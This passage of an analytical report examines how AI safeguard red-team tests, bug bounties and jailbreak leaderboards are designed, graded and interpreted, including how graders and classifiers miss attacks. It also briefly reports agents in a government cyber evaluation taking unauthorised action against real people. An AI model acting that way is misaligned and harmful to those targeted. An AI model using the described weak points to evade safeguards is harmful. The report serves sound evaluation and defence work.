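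Davies also notes that the institute's testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow group of biological requests, but only about ten minutes on other kinds of harmful request. Since the model was the same, its general capability can't explain the difference. Davies attributes it to the developer's work on biological misuse, such as extra training and separate classifiers. Upgrading to a smarter model therefore won't necessarily make misuse harder.

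### Testing with classifiers off and on

A test with the classifiers off measures the model's own refusals and the help it gives when it complies. Anthropic tested Mythos 5's cyber abilities without safeguards to measure this, and because some vetted customers use the model that way. The result also indicates what an attacker could gain if the classifiers failed. It is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user of Fable 5 could get the same help.

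A test with the classifiers on can hide changes in the model. Suppose the model goes from complying with 10% of the attacks in a test to complying with 40%, while the classifiers catch every attack. The attack success rate is 0% both times, so the test doesn't show that the system now depends much more on its classifiers. If attackers later find a way past them, far more attacks will succeed than would have before the model changed.

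Developers can learn more by recording both decisions for every attack. They can let the classifiers score each exchange without blocking it, then check which harmful answers the classifiers would have missed. This gives the conditional miss rate in the formula directly. But real attackers see the blocks and adapt, so developers also have to test the complete system with blocking turned on. A calculation from separate tests can underestimate the measured result, as when Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted 47% and measured 57%.

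The test system also has to match the one that customers use. Most of Anthropic's additional external testers attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. In the public part of its bug bounty, which pays people for finding jailbreaks, Anthropic used the same external classifier but had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8. Those attacks provide useful evidence about the classifier but weaker evidence about Fable 5, whose refusals, probe and abilities differ.

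## How a red-team test is built and what its result shows

Developers run red-team tests to find out how hard their systems are to misuse before someone with bad intentions finds out. They choose a threat, write the requests that attackers should try to get answered, and decide what will count as success. They then choose the attackers and the access to give them, run the test, grade the answers, repair the weaknesses and test again. Each choice affects the result, and some can change it severalfold.

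### From a threat to a pass mark

Sharma and colleagues designed their test around someone without scientific training who wants to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person would need detailed, correct answers to most of a long series of questions, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The researchers therefore looked for universal jailbreaks. They gave attackers ten questions and offered the full reward for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all of them.

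To show why partial success might not be enough, the researchers modelled building a weapon as ten steps, with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. This matches the best any participant managed across all their attempts, which was six detailed answers out of ten. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The researchers present this only as an illustration, and a real attacker could retry a failed step with another jailbreak or look for the missing answer elsewhere.

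Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed by the choice of goal. He argued that a jailbreak answering only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The detailed results partly support his argument. Of the 113 reports participants submitted, nine answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report answered more than five.

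Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on most of the questions in a subject. Nine reports from the bounty would meet that description if answers needed only half the detail. The published result, that no report contained a universal jailbreak, depends on requiring either answers to all ten questions or full detail.

In cybersecurity, one working exploit can do damage by itself, so when Anthropic tested Fable 5 it also counted jailbreaks that completed a single task. It worries more about universal jailbreaks, because they allow harm on a larger scale. The tasks included exploiting software flaws, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. Anthropic designed them so that models as capable as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them, because otherwise a failed attack might only show that the model wasn't good enough at hacking.

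The mix of easy and hard requests also affects the result. In the 2025 bounty, more than 30 reports contained at least half the detail on the easiest question, but only four did on the hardest. A test built from questions like the hardest one would have made the same safeguards look much stronger. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered. This is sensible but requires experts who know what those questions are.

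### Choosing the attackers and their access

Sharma and colleagues ran their bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Selecting for ethical judgement is hard to avoid when the task is to extract weapons information, but it means the testers differ from the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Only 183 of those invited were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks.

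Payment rules affect how much attackers improve a jailbreak. Participants in the 2025 bounty could earn the full reward with answers half as detailed as the unprotected model's, so they had little reason to improve a jailbreak after that. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the maximum payment to $35,000, shifted more of the money towards universal attacks, and added a 5% bonus for each extra answer with at least three-quarters of the unprotected model's detail.

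Feedback can make a test easier than a real attack. The 2025 participants received a description of the system, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would have no grader and would have to test the instructions by following them, which takes far longer and may be dangerous.

The Fable 5 bounties, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, were harder than a real attack in other ways. Participants couldn't connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks. They also couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. But they could write the system prompt and use extra tools, including other AI models, as long as the tested model did the key intellectual work. Otherwise, a success might only have shown what the other models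 could do.

Anthropic's internal automated attacker had fewer restrictions. It used a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training, and after a block it could return to an earlier turn or start again. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, and Opus 4.7, with its default safeguards, to complete 73%. Anthropic does not consider the 5% a sign of significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. That may well be right, but the attacker still had some success on Fable 5, while the people in the private bounty did not. Its ability to go back after a block may be part of the reason.

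### What Anthropic's human campaigns found

Anthropic has published results from several campaigns with human attackers. They covered different systems, so the table gives the version that people actually attacked.

| Campaign | System attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, reported January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers | 183 active participants, about 4,700 hours | No jailbreak answered all ten questions |
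| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chemical-weapons classifiers | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four people answered all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, reported 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe and an exchange classifier | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | One jailbreak answered more than five of eight questions; none answered all eight |
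| Public cyber bounty, to June 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private cyber bounty, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |

Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours people spent on the first bounty by counting the periods in which each person used the system and adjusting the totals with a survey of participants. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The figure in the paper's abstract, "over 3,000 hours", is cautious because it is below that interval, although people may have overstated their hours in the survey. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid out $95,000 in total.

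In the public demonstration, nobody got through all eight questions for the first five of the planned seven days, and then four people did. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last question. The other two did not meet its criteria. The company announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day and later paid the four winners $55,000 in total. If participants worked at an even pace, a five-day demonstration would have recorded about 2,600 hours of attacks and no complete success.

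For Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues set eight questions and counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail. One jailbreak qualified, and it took 30 hours to find. Some people seemed to be using the free access for other purposes, so before counting attempts, the researchers excluded anyone who didn't have more than 5% of their queries blocked.

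In the Fable 5 campaign, both successful jailbreaks in the public bounty worked on simpler tasks with legitimate uses and needed task-specific adjustments. Only the private bounty used Fable 5 itself, and it received one-fiftieth as many submissions as the public one. Anthropic attributes the low volume partly to identity checks and the short duration. It has continued the private programme and pays attackers by the hour, because those who never win a reward tend to lose interest.

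### How graders decide what succeeded

Testers have to decide whether each answer contains enough harmful detail to count as a successful attack. Sharma and colleagues automated this decision with rubrics. Suppose the forbidden question is how to bake sourdough bread. A model without safeguards answers it several times, and another model lists the information that recurs, such as the ratio of water to flour, the rising time and the oven temperature. If the list has 12 items and the unprotected answers contain 10 of them on average, an answer obtained by an attacker needs 5 to reach half the detail of the unprotected answers.

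Grading with a rubric is fast and fairly consistent, but participants learned to exploit it. Many of the best-scoring reports relied on very long answers, which picked up points because of their length, or on questions reworded until they were almost harmless. The researchers concluded that attackers had targeted the grading because it was the weakest part of the system. Some of the nine reports that answered more than six questions may therefore have been less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. Any mistakes in the answers used to write a rubric also carry over into the rubric.

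The threshold for a successful attack varied even within the same paper. In the automated test that gave the 4.4% attack success rate, an answer needed to cover only a quarter of the topics in the unprotected model's answers, as long as at least two of those it covered were harmful and a final check confirmed that it addressed the question. This tested the safeguards more strictly than the bounty did, which required half the detail.

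Graders can also miss successes. In the public demonstration, Claude was the grader, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if it had run the grader again. A model trained to refuse harmful requests is an awkward choice for grading harmful text, though the effect here was probably small because most users resubmitted.

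Some replies open with a refusal and then provide what the user wanted. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) checked a small sample of the answers that his judges had unanimously confirmed as harmful in one set of attacks on Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the sample began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, so a grader who read only the first lines would have counted them as refusals. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognise. Franco considers these replies jailbreaks, which seems right when they give usable instructions, though a list of warning signs may also help a victim.

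Franco's study also shows how much a single grader can inflate the results. An automated attacker tried to get harmful answers from Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and a fast grader marked apparent successes during the attack. Five models from different companies then judged each apparent success, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. Of the 6,840 apparent successes, 3,217 (about 47%) met that standard.

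The share of successes that survived the second check ranged from 15.5% for one type of attack on Opus 4.8 to 93.8% for another on Fable 5.1. The attack success rates after that check were similar, at 7.66% and 8.75%. Dividing each rate by the share that survived gives the rates the first grader would have reported, about 49% and 9%. Part of the difference between the two shares may come from a change of grader, because the attacking model scored its own results in the test on Fable 5.1.

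The five judges disagreed considerably. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the apparent successes, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. For Opus 4.8, the attack success rate over the two types of attack used on all three models was 10.39% if one judge's vote was enough, 5.76% if four were required and 1.37% if all five were. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, but better when more were required. The judges never saw the harmful answers that the first grader missed, so the second check can't recover them.

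A panel of judges may still accept a confident answer that is wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 replies in which models deliberately gave a false answer to a harmful request instead of refusing. Five existing grading methods counted between 57.1% and 95.5% of these replies as successful jailbreaks. Giving a simple grader access to web search lowered its rate only from 57.8% to 57.1%.

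Wu and colleagues built a grader that splits an answer into steps, checks each one against web sources, works out which steps depend on others and then judges whether the whole procedure could work. It accepted 42.2% of the false answers, which is an improvement but still a large share. On a separate set of 262 answers with human labels, it did about as well as the best existing method, so the improvement didn't come just from rejecting more answers of every kind.

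The researchers then applied it to 245 multi-step answers labelled as successful jailbreaks in four public test collections. It rejected none of the 77 answers from one collection, but 22.1%, 34.7% and 51.0% of those from the other three. Overall, it accepted 187 of the 245, or about 76%. The rejections are disagreements with the original labels, and nobody independently established which was right.

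Graders can also miss steps that are in the wrong order. Bread won't rise properly if the baker adds the yeast after baking, even if the recipe includes every step. The researchers rearranged harmless how-to guides so that some steps came before others they depended on. One widely used rubric-based grader changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had originally passed, compared with 61.0% for the new method. But the new method can still pass instructions too vague to follow, and it costs about $200 per 1,000 answers.

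How much the correctness of a model's answer should count depends on the purpose of the test. A wrong answer about making a nerve agent gives an attacker little, but the model should still have refused. Wu and colleagues accept that their method can understate the risk in such cases. A developer could reasonably report both how often the safeguards let an answer through and how often the answer was usable.

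### Repairing the system and testing again

A successful attack may exploit a fault outside the model and the classifier. One report in the 2025 bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues found that an error in the service had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. They did not count it as a jailbreak of the classifiers. That is fair when judging the classifiers, but a user of that service could still have obtained the text.

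Developers also use attacks to improve the classifiers. Anthropic repeatedly added examples from its automated attackers to the training data for Fable 5's cyber classifiers. If developers then retest with the same kind of attacker, its success rate may fall only because the classifiers have learned to recognize its methods. The attacker behind the 5% result was part of this effort, so the figure may make the classifiers look somewhat better than they are. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their tests on stored attacks by using only attacks from people whose work was not in the training data.

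As another precaution, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of their eight questions partway through their series of tests and let participants practise on the old ones. Replacing questions makes it harder to compare earlier and later results, since the new questions may have been easier or harder.

### What it means to find nothing

Suppose that each attempt has the same probability p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is

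(1 − p)^n.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

If 1,000 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, 1,000 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate could still be above zero, and the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, so a test of 1,000 attempts by beginners does not bound the success rate of experts.

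If the 2,000 failed submissions in the private Fable 5 bounty were independent, they would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate per attempt. They almost certainly were not independent, because people tend to try many variations of the same idea. If they came from 20 people who each pursued one approach, there would be closer to 20 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 14% per approach. The same problem affects the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty.

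One way to deal with this is to count people instead of attempts. None of the 183 active participants in the 2025 bounty found a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's standard, which puts an upper bound of about 1.6% on the chance that any one participant would find one. In the public demonstration, one of 339 participants succeeded, or about 0.3%. If the true rate in the bounty had been 0.3%, the chance of all 183 failing would have been 58%. The comparison is rough because the systems and questions differed, but the two results are compatible.

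Measuring a test by its total hours has another weakness, because a hundred people working ten hours each may never find an attack that takes one person 50 hours to develop. Participants in the 2025 bounty averaged about 26 hours each, and those in the demonstration about 11. In later tests of a similar pair of input and output classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues recorded four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. The only such jailbreak against their single exchange classifier took 100 hours.

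The exchange classifier's two jailbreaks were too few to show a clear improvement, and the results for the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system don't show one either. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 on the earlier cascade of two language models. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found at most one in the final system about 48% of the time.

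A bounty can miss jailbreaks that other testers find. Participants in the bounty on the same cascade found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Similarly, the private bounty on Fable 5's safeguards found nothing, while outside testers made some progress against them within hours.

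Long campaigns are still useful evidence that the easy attacks no longer work. Participants in the 2025 bounty tried many established techniques, but Sharma and colleagues found none of the best-known universal jailbreaks in the successful reports. A campaign can also show roughly how much skill and time an attack requires if it records who succeeded and how long they took. Anthropic states its expectation for Fable 5 in terms of skill and time. It does not expect the classifiers to be perfect, but it does expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

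## What independent testers have found

Developers who test their own safeguards design the whole test and decide which results to publish. Outside testers can take over some of these choices, depending on their access, who pays them and who controls publication.

### What outsiders can test

Anyone with an account can attack a public model through its API, which lets software send it requests. FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, tested models from four companies this way in July 2026. Testers with public access attack the same system that customers use, but they can't start until the model is on sale, and they often can't tell which layer stopped them.

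Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) early versions of Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's cyber classifiers, and the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. This let AISI study both what the model could do and how hard it was to get past the safeguards. Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, but it did not complete one on an industrial control system.

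Testers who can see a classifier's scores can find its weak points much faster than those who see only whether it blocked a request. Developers have reason to be careful about sharing these scores, since a leak would also help real attackers. In its account of the Fable 5 tests, Anthropic mentions example tasks and access to the system, but not classifier scores.

Giving testers a less restricted model also carries risks. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an attack in that incident, and has since made its test environment more secure. A developer deciding what to share has to consider how well the tester can contain the model.

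### Who pays and who publishes

Anthropic refers to some of the companies that tested Fable 5's safeguards as vendors, which suggests that it paid them. It also chose the example tasks and published the results in its own system card. Payment doesn't make a finding wrong, and Anthropic published successful attacks, but readers of the card can't tell whether any results were left out.

Gray Swan, which runs bug bounties with Anthropic, also publishes comparisons that include Anthropic's models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan funds these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Gray Swan has also developed safety benchmarks with Nvidia, yet it still reported that Nvidia's open model did worst in the tracker's test of hidden malicious instructions, with attackers compromising it 94.3% of the time.

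FAR.AI also has ties to a company it ranks. In a newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it described continuing talks with OpenAI about strengthening the company's safeguards and said it would share more about its tests after a disclosure period. Such delays give a developer time to fix a weakness before others can exploit it, but they leave customers uninformed in the meantime. Before publishing the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues sent companies an unredacted report so the companies could correct factual errors. Government bodies and established security researchers can request that version. Everyone else can check the counts, thresholds and formulas but cannot repeat the attacks.

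AISI is a government organisation, so its income doesn't depend on satisfying an AI company. However, its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, and without their cooperation it would lose access to their models before release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) does not name the models or developers in its safeguard results, and AISI says it did not intend to compare them. Someone choosing between two chatbots can learn from the report that their safeguards may differ greatly, but not which to choose.

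### What the UK government's testers found

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI's testers were experts who could develop an attack for each system, so the finding doesn't mean that any user could bypass the safeguards.

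AISI found that jailbreaking one leading system took an expert about 40 times as long as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. It tested both on requests for help with biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the resulting jailbreak succeeded on 98% of requests. On the later one, an expert needed more than seven hours to develop a new attack, which succeeded on 89%.

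This comparison covers only two systems, and it probably exaggerates the change somewhat, because the seven hours include the time spent inventing an attack, while the 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else had spent inventing the public one. Still, having to invent an attack is a real obstacle, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts did.

Other comparisons in the report show that progress was uneven. For the same kind of biological request, one provider's recent model took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and another's about ten times as long. An open-weight model took about 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. AISI again cites developers' effort as a reason for the differences, and also their decisions about which products get the best safeguards.

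AISI argues that safeguards delay misuse but does not expect them to prevent all of it, because building a model with a given ability becomes cheaper over time and somebody will eventually release one without effective protection. In a separate 2026 evaluation, it found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Since users can remove an open model's refusals cheaply, that gap is a rough estimate of how long a closed model's cyber safeguards can delay misuse.

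AISI's later work is consistent with its finding that even strong safeguards can fail. In February 2026 it reported that an automated attack could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In October it tested a different safeguard, leaving dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight biological models. This worked without removing too much else, but a user could undo it with further training.

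The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, has published less with AISI about safeguards than about what models can do. In July 2026, the two assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that its cyber abilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. That result shows little about how easily someone could misuse Kimi K3.

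### Outside attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

Besides the bounties, Anthropic's June system card describes five outside tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, though most of the private testers used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single cyber requests, then several steps of some agent tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five more on another technique | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
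| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Not given | No task completed, but inconsistent blocks on borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

AISI made the fastest progress. It developed a jailbreak for single requests in a few hours, then extended the approach to long tasks in which the model uses software tools. The extended jailbreak sometimes got the model through several harmful steps, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole task. AISI was still testing when Fable 5 launched, and it warned against treating the time spent as a measure of the model's robustness or comparing it with other tests. AISI had worked in a short window and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. By late November 2026, its list of posts included no follow-up devoted to Fable 5's safeguards.

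If a single answer counts as a failure, the safeguards did not resist for the several days Anthropic expected. They did better at preventing complete attacks, which were Anthropic's main concern when it built the classifiers' training data.

Trajectory Labs' exploit shows that a determined team could complete at least one serious task. The team developed its strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. Updating a classifier can therefore slow attackers down even when it doesn't stop them. The jailbreaks the team found for simpler tasks did not work on other tasks.

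The unnamed partner's result looks much better for Anthropic than AISI's, although both tested the final safeguards. The partner used 30 jailbreaks that were already public, so Anthropic could have prepared for them, while AISI's testers developed their own. Outsiders also can't judge the partner's experience or interests without knowing who it was.

### How FAR.AI built its leaderboard

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defences against AI misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. In FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), he said there was "remarkably little independent, systematic evidence" of how well safeguards worked. The leaderboard is meant to provide such evidence by running the same attacks against every company's model.

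Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources. They rebuilt the blocks instead of copying published prompts because developers often patch the exact wording that circulates. Twenty-three of the blocks can carry a harmful request by themselves, 21 add something to an attack, 17 change its form, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can combine into more than 100 million different attacks.

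The researchers tested 1,500 combinations. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer built the other 500 by choosing blocks that tend to work. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the model's answers.

The testers wrote 360 harmful requests as targets, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests with dangerous content but no stated harmful purpose. The other half were less technical and made the harm obvious. Outside experts reviewed the technical requests and agreed less about those on chemistry and explosives, where legitimate work overlaps more with misuse.

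The researchers first sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 never complied, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied with one request, and Grok 4.5 complied with 15. Nearly all the later successes must therefore have come from the jailbreaks.

Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a three-stage filter, separately for each model and area.

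| Stage | Requests in the area | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 successes |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 successes |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 successes, or 75% |

An attack that passed the last stage counted as a universal jailbreak. The first stage saves most of the money while discarding few effective attacks. If each result is independent, an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least four times out of eight, compared with about 6% for one that works 20% of the time.

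### How the graders affected the count

A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave each answer three scores from 0 to 1. An answer had to meet all three thresholds, which were 0.75 for complying with the request, 0.75 for relevance, and 0.5 for the share of expected harmful information it contained.

To check this grading, the FAR.AI team labelled 600 answers by hand. After a review of the disagreements, the automated grades matched the human labels in 89.0% of cases. The automated grader counted 8 of the 354 unsuccessful attacks as successes (2.3%) and missed 58 of the 246 successful ones (23.6%).

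Reviewers rechecked only the 84 answers on which the grader and the first human label disagreed. They did not know either verdict, which is good practice, but this kind of review can only raise the agreement rate, because it skips answers on which the two agreed but may both have been wrong. Agreement was 86% before the review. The labellers were red-teamers, not specialists in weapons or biology.

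The missed successes make the 75% bar stricter than it looks. If an attack truly works on a share p of requests and the error rates are the same for every attack, the grader will on average record a success rate of

0.764p + 0.023(1 − p).

For this to reach 75%, p has to be about 98%, so an attack that really worked on nine out of ten requests would usually fall short. In biology, where the grader missed a third of the successful answers, even a perfect attack would score only about 67% on average. The miss rate can't have been that high for every attack, because ten reached 75% in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than it appears.

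The validation also couldn't measure how often the grader misses successful jailbreaks on the best-defended models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because the final labels for the 100 answers from each contained none. Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to reverse the ranking, given how large the differences between models were.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks or none

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
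|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Each jailbreak in the table was universal in at least one of the five areas. On the two weaker models, expert-built attacks were universal far more often than random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weak areas as the random search.

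The next table gives the results by area. It also gives the share of plain harmful requests that each service blocked before the model began to write, which the researchers could detect. This share is averaged over the two sets, and for Fable 5 it was 100% in every area.

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost of a jailbreak | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost of a jailbreak |
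|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 90% | 99% | Over $14,200 | 82% | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology was the only area in which all four services blocked most plain requests, and the only one in which the researchers found no universal jailbreak for any of them. Early blocks may well have helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry, where it blocked almost no plain requests before the model started writing. Its protection there must have come from the model's refusals or a later check.

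### Where the dollar figures come from

The headline averages divide what the researchers spent by the number of jailbreaks they found. A real attacker needs only one, so the costs by area come from a different calculation. It assumes that the attacker draws attacks at random, screens each on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on 103. Timm and colleagues chose 103 because it is enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

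c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R,

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of attacks that pass the screen, and N is the number of attacks in the pool. W is the number that should pass both the screen and the confirmation, and R is a correction that raises the cost when the successes are near-copies of one another.

If 10% of attacks pass the screen, the attacker needs an average of 17.5 attempts per attack instead of 103. If 20 attacks in a pool of 1,000 work, the attacker has to try about 50 to find one. Without the screen, the estimated cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in chemistry rises from $102 to $719.

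When no attack works, W is close to zero and the estimated cost becomes infinite. The researchers then replace W with 3.0, the 95% upper bound for a test with no successes, which gives the lower bound of $14,200. If the pool contains any universal jailbreaks, they are probably rare enough that a random search would cost at least that much on average. A lucky attacker could pay less, and the bound doesn't apply to attackers who adapt to the model's answers, because they aren't searching at random.

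The bound is the same for every model and area without a universal jailbreak, even though the services charge different prices, so it can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. FAR.AI claims a more than hundredfold gap by comparing $14,200 with Grok 4.5's average of $58. Under the cost model used for individual areas, the gap between Grok 4.5 and the bound ranges from about 69-fold in cyber to 139-fold in chemistry.

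FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of $24 for a cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5, compared with $206 in the table above. The lower figure appears to be an average over all the jailbreaks found. When Timm and colleagues varied the main assumptions behind their estimates, the dollar amounts changed but the order of the AI models did not. All the figures are based on the assumption that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

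### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discoverable attack of the kinds tested reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only protection that other developers already provide, so a model that fails it is behind the state of the art. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks the standard doesn't cover.

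The leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues considered too expensive to run across so many requests. It also doesn't test models as agents with tools. This omission may not make Fable 5 look safer than it is, since AISI found it easier to get single answers from the model than complete agent tasks. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so some jailbreaks may have produced instructions that don't work.

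FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release major models. The July edition predates Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so its results may not apply to them.

### Why "none found" and "found in every system" can both be true

AISI's sweeping result is compatible with FAR.AI's clean result for two models. AISI tested whether experts could find a universal jailbreak if they were free to invent one, while FAR.AI tested whether any of 1,500 fixed attacks would work. Both results could hold for the same system. For example, AISI's expert had to develop a new attack for the later model in its fortyfold comparison, so a test limited to familiar attacks might well have found nothing.

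AISI's statement covers systems it had examined by December 2025, while FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. AISI's interim findings on Fable 5 did not include a jailbreak that reliably completed long cyber tasks, so they don't add that model to the systems for which AISI has found universal jailbreaks.

Results for Opus 4.8 illustrate the limits of static tests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any area, but Anthropic's adaptive automated attacker got it to complete 57% of the short cyber tasks, some of them simple and dual-use. FAR.AI's result therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.8 would usually resist a persistent attacker.

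Adaptive attacks can also change which model looks safest. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% in conversations. For Anthropic's models, the rate rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%.

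More than half of the models Cisco tested had a gap of at least 15 percentage points between the two tests. FAR.AI's ranking could therefore change if it added adaptive attacks, although Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have a very large lead. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker also shows that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

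## Why new forms of attack escape detection

A classifier learns to distinguish harmful from harmless exchanges using labelled examples. Training finds one of many boundaries that separate those examples equally well but classify unfamiliar inputs differently. For example, a machine trained to sort yellow lemons from green limes could rely on either shape or colour, since both work perfectly on the training fruit. If it relies on colour, it will sort an unripe, green lemon as a lime, and tests on yellow lemons and green limes won't reveal the problem.

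Unripe lemons turn up by chance, but attackers go looking for whatever the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of familiar attacks and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and only 1% of the attacks in its test are unfamiliar. Its measured false negative rate is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 60% ≈ 1.6%.

For an attacker who sends only unfamiliar attacks, the rate is 60%.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

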